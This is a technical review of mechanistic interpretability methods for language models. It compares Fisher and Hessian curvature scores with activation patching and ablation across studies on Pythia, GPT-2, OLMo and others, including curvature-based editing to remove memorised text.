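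By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope along the whole path, multiplied by the size of the change, equals the patching effect exactly. For the gate, ten evenly spaced slopes give −3.99. If each head needs its own path, ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes. Moving all components together takes fewer passes, but it mixes their interactions into each score. In Pythia-410M, the error on names was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35, although finer averages should approach the exact effect. Either the readout jumps within a very short stretch of the path, or some of the reported error comes from something other than the size of the change, such as a mismatch in how the code computes the two quantities.

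Averaging over more prompts does not reliably remove these errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. For factual completion in two Qwen models, they patched some heads exactly on one set of prompts and used the average errors to correct the estimates on new prompts. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, but the same procedure raised the error by 52% on the names task in one of the models.

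In their results for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the damage varies greatly between tasks. They replaced the largest estimates in a layer with exact measurements until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. Out of 14,336 neurons, this took 32 measurements for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the names task and 5,664 for factual completion.

### Curvature as a warning

Zhang and Wang's Hessian contains the second derivatives of a signed readout with respect to an activation, and they evaluate it along one shift, on one pair of prompts. It is easy to confuse with a Fisher matrix, which contains second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to weights. A large $\delta^\top H\delta$ means that a linear estimate is likely to fail, not that the component is important.

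Suppose patching changes the output $h$ of each of two components from 1 to −1. One component contributes $3h$ to the logit difference and the other contributes $5h^2$. For the linear component, $H$ is zero and patching changes the logit difference by −6. For the squared component, the first-order term is −20 and the second-order term is 20, so the logit difference doesn't change. A ranking by $|\delta^\top H\delta|$ would put the squared component first, although patching it has no effect.

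The Fisher matrix does not provide this warning, even when it is taken with respect to an activation, because it contains no second derivatives of the logits. It is close to zero at the gate's clean value, just as it would be for a component that later layers ignore. Gradients have the same weakness. Work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, has since replaced gradients with ablations.

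### Flat regions in activation space

If activations in trained networks often fall where the gate is flat, a derivative measured there will tend to understate the effect of a swap. Several groups have looked for such regions by moving the residual stream gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They moved the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's activations to the other's in 50 steps and measured how far the network's final activations moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. The change was close to linear for prompts with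 similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and for models with random weights. The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models. They reported similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

MLP layers seem to produce most of this flatness. When Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*) held the MLP outputs constant along the path in GPT-2 Large, the flat regions disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Each layer made the regions flatter and the jump between them steeper, so linear estimates should be worse for early components, whose effects pass through more layers. Zhang and Wang's measurements in GPT-2 are consistent with this. Their estimate of how fast the curvature changes fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but they found no such trend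 in Gemma-2-2B.

A flat region need not rule out a quadratic score. If the output depended on the shift only through some increasing function of $\delta^\top F\delta$, the quadratic form could still put different shifts in the right order. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more general form. They rotated activations toward pairs of directions and recorded the angle at which the output left its flat region. They then fitted

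$$R(\delta)=\Phi_R\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,|v_i\cdot\delta|^p\Bigr),$$

where the $v_i$ are the directions, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $\Phi_R$ is a function of one number. A quadratic form corresponds to $p=2$. Random directions gave a median $p$ of 2.02, while directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, gave 2.30. The exponent stayed above 2 in six models and when they measured the output by KL divergence.

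The difference is consistent but small. With $p=2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% longer than either direction alone to leave the flat region, whereas a quadratic form predicts no difference. A 5% error would rarely reorder components whose effects differ by a factor of two. The small size of the difference may also explain why Shafran and Geva found such close agreement with the quadratic prediction, since they used random directions.

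The most recent measurements come from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They followed circular paths through pairs of activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, passed each point through several layers and measured how fast the result moved. Activations from natural text lay in slow regions with a fast barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in slow regions, but a pair generally shared one region with no barrier. The probability that a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair (the AUROC) was 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. A swap between natural prompts is therefore the kind of change most likely to cross a barrier. However, Finlayson and colleagues measured movement inside the network, so the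 height of a barrier does not directly show how much the prediction changes.

Other experiments measured how soon a linear estimate breaks down. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) reports that the response is linear only within a limited range of change sizes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) follows paths from clean to corrupted activations and reports that the departure from linearity grew with distance. A quarter of the way along, the departure was already about twice as large on inputs where the model failed to recover from the corruption as on inputs where it recovered.

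The forum post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* gives a way to predict the largest change for which a linear estimate is acceptable. The limit is the point where the second- and third-order terms together reach half the first-order term. For the saturated gate, this allows $h$ to move by about 0.08, or 4% of the swap. In tests of steering directions in eight small language models, the correlations between predicted and measured limits were 0.49 to 0.80. At a steering strength of 1, the linear estimate failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. In a related test, attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect.

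Most of these experiments change the whole residual stream at one position, whereas patching a single head replaces only one of the terms summed in that stream. Many single-head patches may be too small to leave a flat region. This would be consistent with the low median error that Zhang and Wang found for heads, and with the much larger errors for the heads with the greatest effects. Testing this requires varying the size of an intervention on individual components, as Ji and colleagues did with ablations in Pythia-1B.

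## What happens when both are measured on the same components?

Ji and colleagues scored all 144 heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B by curvature and by ablation. For both, they used the same strings, the same positions within them and the same readout, the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Any disagreement between the rankings must therefore come from the size or direction of the change. The direction includes the units that determine how much each weight counts.

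### A task with a known circuit

Each string starts with "Brackets:" and continues with four types of bracket, correctly nested to a depth of at most 16. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A short algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack of open brackets, so the experimenters know exactly what a network would need to track at every position.

Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. Its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of 5,475 scored positions. In 77% of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which the rules usually allow at the same point. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

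Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using curvature. They zero-ablated each component, then restored components one by one to an ablated model until it regained 80% of the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. They used attention patterns, further interventions and probes (linear maps fitted to read a quantity from the activations) to assign roles to 26 components. The first layer encodes the current token, components in layers 1 to 5 track the stack, later heads look up which type of bracket is open, and late MLP layers shape the answer.

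In a test of these roles, removing only the 24 stack-encoding directions from the outputs of the stack-tracking components reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that a real mechanism underlies the ablation effects on these strings.

### The local learning coefficient

Their curvature score for the final model is an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. If we pick parameter settings at random near the trained one, some fraction of them keep the KL divergence below $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this fraction falls roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

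If the divergence is $(u+v)^2$, for example, the settings where it is below $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The LLC is then $\tfrac12$, although there are two parameters, because changing $u$ and $v$ by opposite amounts has no effect. In general, each independent direction adds $\tfrac12$ if the divergence rises quadratically along it, however steeply, and $\tfrac14$ if it rises as the fourth power.

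The LLC itself is therefore a count of constrained directions, but the estimate need not be. Ji and colleagues drew parameter changes $u$ for one component with a probability density proportional to

$$e^{-\tau K(u)}\,\exp\bigl(-\|u\|^2/2r^2\bigr),$$

averaged $K$ over the draws and multiplied by $\tau$. If $K$ is quadratic, the result is the smooth count $q(t)$ defined earlier, with $t=\tau r^2$. They used $\tau=1{,}000$ and $r=0.1$, which gives $t=10$. At that setting nearly all of the terms $t\mu_i$ are small, so the estimate is close to ten times the Fisher trace (as they define it, half the sum of the curvatures).

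The measurements support this. In the final model, the Fisher traces of the eight first-layer heads add up to 0.412, and the sampled LLC estimates for the same heads, made on another batch of strings, add up to 4.14. These estimates average about 0.5 per head, although a head with 2.1 million parameters could have an LLC of up to about a million. Over all 144 components, the estimate and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.997, so comparing the estimates with ablation in effect tests the Fisher trace.

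The draws used to estimate the LLC had to stay close to the trained weights. The usual sampler takes gradient steps with added noise. With settings from one of their earlier sweeps, it raised the final model's average loss at closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, so an average over its draws would have described a broken network. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 10.83. Stronger localisation kept the sampler near the trained weights, but then the gradient hardly affected its path. They therefore used a different sampler for the final model and checked that four independent chains agreed.

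### Rankings in the final model

On the bracket strings, the rank correlation between the LLC estimate and the KL divergence caused by zero ablation was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among the 128 heads, and 0.80 among the 16 MLP layers. If the scores had a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that the two rankings order about 27% of all pairs of components differently. The MLP correlation is imprecise because there are only 16 layers, and its rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.9.

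Mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average at that position, also gave 0.64. Over the whole set of components, it agreed no less well than zero ablation, although it should have agreed less well if large constant outputs were the main source of disagreement.

Ji and colleagues measured both the curvature and the ablation effects again on 177 closing brackets in ordinary text, and the agreement nearly disappeared. The correlation was 0.16 over all components and −0.18 among heads. With mean ablation, it was 0.14 and −0.19. The negative values are only about two standard errors from zero, so they are weak evidence of a reversed ranking, but they are good evidence that the correlation among heads is well below the 0.51 measured on artificial strings.

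Both measurements used the natural text, so a mismatch in the data can't explain this drop. Both rankings also changed by similar amounts between the two kinds of input. The correlation between components' scores on brackets and on natural text was 0.61 for the LLC estimate and 0.67 for zero ablation.

On natural text, however, nearly all of the curvature in the KL divergence comes from changes in the prediction other than which closing bracket is favored, such as how likely a closing bracket is at all. Ji and colleagues repeated the curvature measurement for 18 components with a divergence that compares only the four closing brackets with one another. The median score was 68% of the original on artificial strings but only 0.06% on natural text. The ablation scores used the same full-vocabulary divergence as the original curvature scores, so the choice of divergence does not explain why the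 two disagree, but it does limit what can be concluded about the bracket circuit from the natural-text result.

### Shrinking the ablation

Zero ablation is a large change, so its size is an obvious possible explanation for the discrepancy. Ji and colleagues tested this by replacing each component's output $h$ with $(1-\epsilon)h$ and setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At the smallest strengths, the divergence grew almost exactly as $\epsilon^2$, with median fitted exponents of 2.000 to 2.001, so those ablations were well within the range where the effect is approximately quadratic.

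The correlation with the LLC estimate hardly changed with strength. On bracket strings, it stayed at about 0.64. On natural text, it was 0.19 at 1% strength and 0.16 at full strength, and the correlation among heads was negative throughout. The random weight changes used to measure curvature were also small enough. At $r=0.1$, their average divergence differed from the quadratic estimate by a median of only 0.65%. The two rankings disagree just as much when both changes are small, so the size of the change cannot explain the disagreement.

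The remaining explanation is that the two measures cover different directions. A 1% ablation in effect measures the gain Fisher, while the Fisher trace covers every direction in which the weights can move the output. The correlations at 1% strength are therefore very nearly correlations between the trace and the gain Fisher. In the derivation this experiment tests, the ratio $k_c$ between a component's patching effect and its trace varies enough between components to reorder many of them.

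The 1% and full ablations in the sweep may still rank the components differently, since two different rankings can be equally far from a third. The sweep is also consistent with the large effects of perturbation size that Zhang and Wang found, because they compared slopes with full swaps between prompts and used a signed readout. In their experiments, attribution patching tended to underestimate heads with large clean activations, where the swap made a particularly large change.

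### Changing the units of the weights

The curvature scores above measure each weight matrix in units of its own root-mean-square entry. Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same network and inputs, but added noise with the same absolute standard deviation, 0.001, to every weight as their software stores it. The correlation with the same zero-ablation effects rose from 0.64 to 0.861 on bracket strings and from 0.16 to 0.561 on natural text.

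This control changed both the scale of the noise and the relative weight given to each parameter, but the scale probably accounts for little of the improvement. In the new units, the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace had a rank correlation of more than 0.998, and the trace does not depend on the size of the noise. The LLC estimates in the original and new units are thus both nearly equivalent to traces, and they differ because of the units. Their correlation with each other was only 0.722 on bracket strings and 0.556 on natural text, so changing the units reordered the components about as much as switching from curvature to ablation did.

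The direction of the improvement is surprising, because the earlier calculation for output matrices suggests that measuring a matrix relative to its own entries should put its shifts on the scale of the component's output, which is also the scale of a zero ablation. Absolute units have no such justification, and scores in them depend on how the weights are scaled. However, the calculation covers only the output matrix, while a head's trace also includes its query, key and value matrices.

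Reports of a correlation between curvature and ablation therefore need to state the units. If researchers chose the units after seeing the ablation effects, the agreement would partly reflect that choice. The figure of 0.861 comes from a control experiment on one model, so it doesn't justify preferring absolute units elsewhere.

### Following each component through training

Ji and colleagues also tested whether each component's curvature and ablation effect rose and fell together during training. They took the change in each measure from one saved state to the next, adjusted for changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and correlated the adjusted changes. Because this compares the measures over time within one component, a high correlation would not imply that the two methods rank components alike. They used six of the 154 saved states to choose settings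 and the other 148 for the statistics.

For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. The association was much weaker for the values themselves than for their changes, at 0.15 after the same adjustments. An independent batch of strings gave nearly the same results for a panel of 33 components.

Most of this association is shared across the whole model rather than specific to individual components. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the median ablation effect over all components, rather than its own, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the ablation effect of a random other component, it was 0.26. The traces of two different components typically had a rank correlation of 0.91 during training. The trace still carries some information about individual components, since it followed a component's own ablation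 effect better than a typical other component's in 82% of cases. But it is much better at showing when something changed than which component changed, which limits its use for monitoring training by curvature and intervening only where the curvature changes.

The gain Fisher does better on both counts. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, but only 0.12 with changes in the median component's. Once the analysis included the gain Fisher, the trace added almost nothing (0.07). A close match is expected, because scaling an output slightly and scaling it to zero are changes along the same line. Still, the result shows that, for most components, the curvature at one end of that line predicts how the effect at the other end changes during training. Among the 26 circuit components, the correlation was lower, at 0.80.

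Ji and colleagues measured the gain Fisher by scaling each component's output up and down and rerunning the network, which saves no work over patching. A faster method is to sample a label from the model at every position and run a single backward pass per text, which gives an unbiased estimate for all components at once.

They also tried the smooth count at a much larger $t$, where it does count directions. Its changes correlated at 0.47 with ablation changes for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Their explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions the data already constrain, which a count does not measure.

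#### Why a trace can change without the component changing

The units also affect the curves over time. Head 1 in layer 14 is one of the heads that look up the open bracket. Its trace relative to the size of the final weights began at 0.048, fell to 0.018 by step 2,000 and ended at 0.050, which makes the head look about as constrained before training as after it. Its trace relative to the size of the weights at each saved state rose fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.050. Across the seven components that Ji and colleagues measured both ways, the median rank correlation between a component's two curves was 0.60.

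Even in fixed units, a component's trace can change because other parts of the network have changed. To separate these effects from those of the component's own weights, Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks that took some weights from one saved state and the rest from a later one. They attributed 44% of the changes in the trace mainly to later layers, 35% to earlier layers and 21% to the component's own weights. Late in training, when most traces rose, the changes in the components' own weights alone would typically have lowered them. A rising trace therefore doesn't show that the component itself has learned something, though an ablation effect also depends on the rest of the network.

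### The eight first-layer heads

The first-layer heads are a test of what happens when several components share a function, as backup heads do. The table shows the drop in the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one.

| Training step | Sum of eight single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
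| 143,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

The redundancy seen in the middle of training had largely disappeared by the end, when the single effects accounted for most of the joint effect.

Ji and colleagues report that changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their single ablation effects (0.71) but not with the joint ablation effect (0.03). They measured the single effects by KL divergence and the joint effect by the drop in logit difference. With logit difference for both, the correlations are 0.22 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40) and 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20), and the intervals overlap. The traces clearly fail to track the joint effect, but part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.03 comes from measuring the two effects differently.

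Measuring the curvature of the whole group did not reveal the redundancy either. At step 32,000, the joint LLC estimate was 1.80 and the eight separate estimates summed to 1.84, a 2% difference that is within sampling error. At that same step, ablating the heads together had about 36 times the combined effect of ablating them one at a time. In the final model, where ablation effects were much closer to additive, the gap between the estimates had grown to 5.8%. A joint estimate below the sum is consistent with the bound for quadratic losses given earlier, and the gap measures only the extent to which small weight changes in different heads affect the same predictions.

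Higher derivatives carry some information about these interactions. For 43 pairs of circuit components, Ji and colleagues measured how scaling one output changed the model's response to scaling the other, excluding anything the Fisher matrix already captures. Over training, this quantity correlated weakly with the part of the effect of ablating both components that their individual ablation effects did not explain. The median adjusted correlation was 0.14 to 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The association recurred on three independent batches, but it is too weak to identify which components back each other up.

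### From ablation to prompt pairs

These results come from one model and one artificial task, and the interventions are ablations rather than patches between matched prompts. Curvature's agreement with mean ablation is weak evidence that it would agree with patching. In Li and Janson's experiments on GPT-2 small, mean ablation and prompt-pair patching had a rank correlation of 0.825. If the same correlation held in Pythia-1B, a correlation of 0.64 between curvature and mean ablation would be compatible with a correlation anywhere from 0.09 to 0.96 between curvature and patching.

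As of December 2026, no published study appears to have ranked the same components by both a Fisher or Hessian score and prompt-pair patching and reported how well the rankings agree. The nearest earlier work on transformers is *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), in which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLP layers and tracked all 16 of its heads. For each head, they computed the trace of the Hessian of the loss and the effects of zero, mean and resample ablation.

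Wang, Hoogland and colleagues compared the Hessian traces and ablation curves visually. The two heads that attend to the previous token, and one that attends to the current token, stood out in both. One of the two induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, also stood out in both, but the other was harder to distinguish by either method. This evidence is encouraging but informal, since similar curves over time do not establish that the two methods would rank the heads alike. The Hessian traces were also noisy, and the researchers considered them inconclusive on computer code.

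Research on pruning image networks has reported rank correlations, again using removal as the intervention. The components are filters, each of which produces one channel, or feature map, of a layer's output. In 2016, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* compared several scores with the effect of removing each feature map. A first-order estimate correlated better with that effect than the second-derivative score from *Optimal Brain Damage* did.

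In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) attached a multiplier, or gate, to each filter and scored the filter by the squared slope of the loss with respect to that gate. Squaring the slope for each image before averaging makes the score an empirical version of the gain Fisher. On three networks trained on ImageNet, the score's rank correlation with the squared change in loss from removing the filter was 0.944, 0.982 and 0.944. Within single layers the average correlations were lower, from 0.800 to 0.898, so part of the overall agreement came from differences between layers. This is consistent with the results in Pythia-1B, where curvature along the direction of the ablation predicted the ablation's effect far better than curvature summed over all directions.

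But the choice of direction does not always prevent errors due to size from changing the ranking. In a smaller network, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.901 for the *Optimal Brain Damage* score when they placed the gates after batch normalisation, and 0.299 when they placed some of them before it. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output to a standard spread, so it largely undoes a 5% reduction and leaves almost no curvature to measure, but it cannot restore an output of zero. Pythia-1B instead normalises the whole residual stream, so scaling one head's output still changes that head's share of the stream.

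## What does averaging curvature over data hide?

A Fisher score is an average over inputs, so a direction in weight space can score low even if the model's output on a few inputs depends on it completely. If the behaviour that a patching study isolates is rare in the text used to estimate curvature, averaging alone may make the Fisher and patching rankings disagree.

### One input in a thousand

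Suppose that along one direction of a component's weights, the KL divergence has a curvature of 100 on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The average curvature is 0.1. A second direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, so it ranks first. If we move the weights by 0.3 along each direction and the quadratic estimate holds, the results are:

| | Rare direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
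| Average curvature | 0.1 | 1 |
| Divergence on the rare input | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Divergence on any other input | 0 | 0.045 |
| Average divergence | 0.0045 | 0.045 |

If the model was nearly certain of the next token on the rare input, a divergence of 4.5 makes that token about 90 times less likely. But average divergence ranks the directions in the same order as average curvature, so an experimenter who removed each direction and averaged the effect over the same inputs would also overlook the direction that matters on the rare input.

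Averaging hides less in the Fisher trace of a whole component than in a ranking of single directions. If a component has 1,000 directions like the rare one, each used by a different input, the curvature along each still averages only 0.1, but the trace adds them up to 100. Averaging can make the trace low only if most inputs make little use of the component.

K-FAC, however, can dilute the curvature of a rare direction twice, because it multiplies an average over activations by an average over gradients. If both the activation and the gradient that define the direction occur only on the one input in 1,000, each average contains a factor of 1/1,000, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 0.0001 instead of 0.1. EK-FAC, a variant described in *Under the Influence* (2026), keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one with another pass over the data, which would restore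 the 0.1 in this example.

### Removing the low-curvature parts of a language model

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire used this effect of averaging to edit a model. Earlier studies had found unusually high curvature at individual memorised examples, though some measured it with respect to the input rather than the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that when an image generator begins to memorise, the training images it copies have higher curvature than those it does not.

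Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the sharp directions differ from one memorised example to the next, so they should look flat when curvature is averaged over a whole data set, while directions that many inputs share should keep a moderate curvature. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) supports the claim that the sharp directions differ, citing evidence that memorised examples correspond to orthogonal directions of the loss Hessian. Fisher curvatures are never negative, so averaging can only dilute them, although Merullo and colleagues describe the sharp directions as largely cancelling.

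Their main experiments used OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. After estimating curvature with K-FAC, they compared how strongly memorised and other ("clean") text activated directions of high and low curvature. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than clean text did, while clean text activated the highest-curvature tenth 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

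A difference in activation does not show that the model needs those directions, so Merullo and colleagues removed them. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of K-FAC's gradient matrix $G$ and activation matrix $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. Any weight matrix can be written in this basis as

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j,$$

and K-FAC assigns the term $u_iv_j^\top$ a curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the terms with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, then set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero. They did this for two matrices in each of the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25. Each deleted term had low curvature, but together the deleted terms carried up to 40% of the K-FAC trace of those matrices.

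They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of text to forget and text to keep to learn which individual weights to remove. They also tried truncating the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weight matrices, which keeps only the directions along which a matrix itself is largest and needs no data. The table gives the share of memorised passages that the model still reproduced exactly. None of the methods had used the historical quotes. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures performance on ordinary text, and lower is better.

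| Edit | Passages from training data | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit thus suppressed far more of the unseen quotes than BalancedSubnet did, at a slightly lower perplexity. Its effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
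|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, editing the model lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when no source text was provided, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the relevant Wikipedia page was. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Within one reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on evaluating true-or-false expressions but fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects.

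The results for factual relations come closest to the one-in-a-thousand example. Accuracy on the rarest relations, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the most common ones changed by only a few points. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations only roughly by frequency, using results from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

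Deleting the weight terms that averaged curvature ranked lowest reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics by about a third, so a low average score does not mean that a part is dispensable. Merullo and colleagues detected this loss by testing each ability separately. The rise in perplexity on general text corresponds to an increase of only 0.18 in the average loss per token, which would not reveal that arithmetic had suffered and logic had not.

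Rare use may not explain all of the damage. Some of the deleted terms may have mattered because their coefficients were large. In the quadratic estimate, deleting one term raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, but the edit removed terms based only on their curvature, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Deleting a term with a curvature of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10 raises the estimated loss ten times as much as deleting a term with a curvature and coefficient of 1, even if every input uses both equally.

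SVD, which doesn't use curvature, reduced recitation in the 7B model about as well as K-FAC, which also weakens the case that curvature is needed to find these parts. K-FAC had a clearer advantage elsewhere. The 1B model still recited 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after SVD. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, both edits cut recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after K-FAC and 58.9% after SVD.

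The low-curvature parts are not necessarily memories, either. BalancedSubnet suppressed passages from the training data almost as well as K-FAC but left GSM8K accuracy at 61.0%, so stopping that recitation did not require much of the damage to arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that such parts may instead contain precise mechanisms that few inputs use. They concede in Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* that the edit can be heavy-handed.

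### The exact Fisher matrix

K-FAC's errors could have affected these results, especially for rare directions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on networks small enough for them to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 ordinary images and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. They then kept only the part of one layer's weights along the directions of highest curvature.

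In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for nearly full accuracy on the ordinary images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. This supports Merullo and colleagues' account without relying on K-FAC. But in the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as more directions were kept, so low average curvature did not single out memorised content there.

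The separation also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. When Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the ordinary images wrong labels, a Fisher matrix computed only on correctly labelled images separated the real task from the memorised labels. With the mislabelled images included, the separation weakened in a late layer and broke down when they edited the whole network at once.

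They also tested whether each memory has its own directions. For one noise image at a time, they removed the nine directions of highest curvature in that image's Fisher matrix. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%, but accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. The memorised noise images therefore share some of their directions.

In a small transformer trained on regression problems, keeping only the high-curvature part of the second block's MLP improved performance on new problems but worsened it on memorised ones. This recovered roughly half of the performance on new problems that the model had lost through overfitting. Doing the same in any of the other five attention or MLP layers worsened performance on both new and memorised problems. High curvature therefore marked the general solution only in the second block's MLP.

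### Curvature on the task's own data

If averaging over general text hides a direction, one can compute the Fisher matrix on the task's inputs instead. In the one-in-a-thousand example, using only the rare input gives curvatures of 100 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

Work on knowledge editing shows how much the choice of data can matter. Editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit change an MLP matrix to add facts, while limiting changes along the input directions that a reference text uses. They represent those directions with K-FAC's activation matrix $A$, usually computed on Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the reference text. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to an OLMo-2 model, GSM8K accuracy was 35.2% with Wikipedia and 48.5% with a sample of the model's own training mixture. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 10.9% with Wikipedia and 79.9% with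 text the model generated.

Directions that a model uses for mathematics can therefore look unused on encyclopedia text. This is strong evidence for matching the data to the task, but not for the Fisher matrix as a whole, because Kwon and colleagues show that the gradient matrix $G$ has no effect on these editors' solutions.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used both K-FAC matrices in *CrispEdit*, computing them on data chosen to represent the abilities they wanted to keep. They confined their edits to low-curvature directions and report that performance on those abilities fell by less than 1% on average. They treated flat directions as safe to edit, whereas Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic depends on such directions. The two results are compatible because a direction that is flat on one data set may not be flat on another, and because adding a limited update along a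 direction differs from deleting everything stored along it.

However, using the same data for both does not make curvature agree with patching. Ji and colleagues measured curvature and ablation on the same natural text and still found almost no correlation. Even a task-specific Fisher trace has no sign and includes directions in which a patch does not move the component's output.

The size of the change also remains a problem, particularly when the model is confident. Suppose that on half of a task's prompts, component A supplies all of the log-odds for the correct token, a value of 7. On the other half, component B supplies all of them, a value of 1. With only two possible tokens, the scores on the prompts where each component is active are:

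| Measure | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| KL divergence after zero ablation | 0.686 | 0.111 |

B's curvature score is more than four times A's, although A's ablation score is six times B's. When a prediction is almost certain, a small change in the logits barely changes the probabilities, so the gain Fisher is low even for a component that supplies the whole answer. If a model recites memorised text with near certainty, even a Fisher matrix computed on that text may understate the importance of the components the recitation depends on.

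### Averages in patching

Patching scores are usually averages too, and with a signed readout, effects of opposite sign can cancel as well as being diluted. If patching one component lowers the logit difference by 3 on 60% of prompt pairs and raises it by 4 on the other 40%, its average effect is −0.2, but its average absolute effect is 3.4. If patching a second component lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on every pair, that component ranks above the first by the size of the average effect but below it by average absolute effect.

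Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but to reduce cancellation, their attribution patching estimate takes absolute values before averaging. The estimate can therefore differ from the exact score even if every linear estimate is correct. Taking absolute values first also prevents random variation between prompts from averaging out and removes the score's sign.

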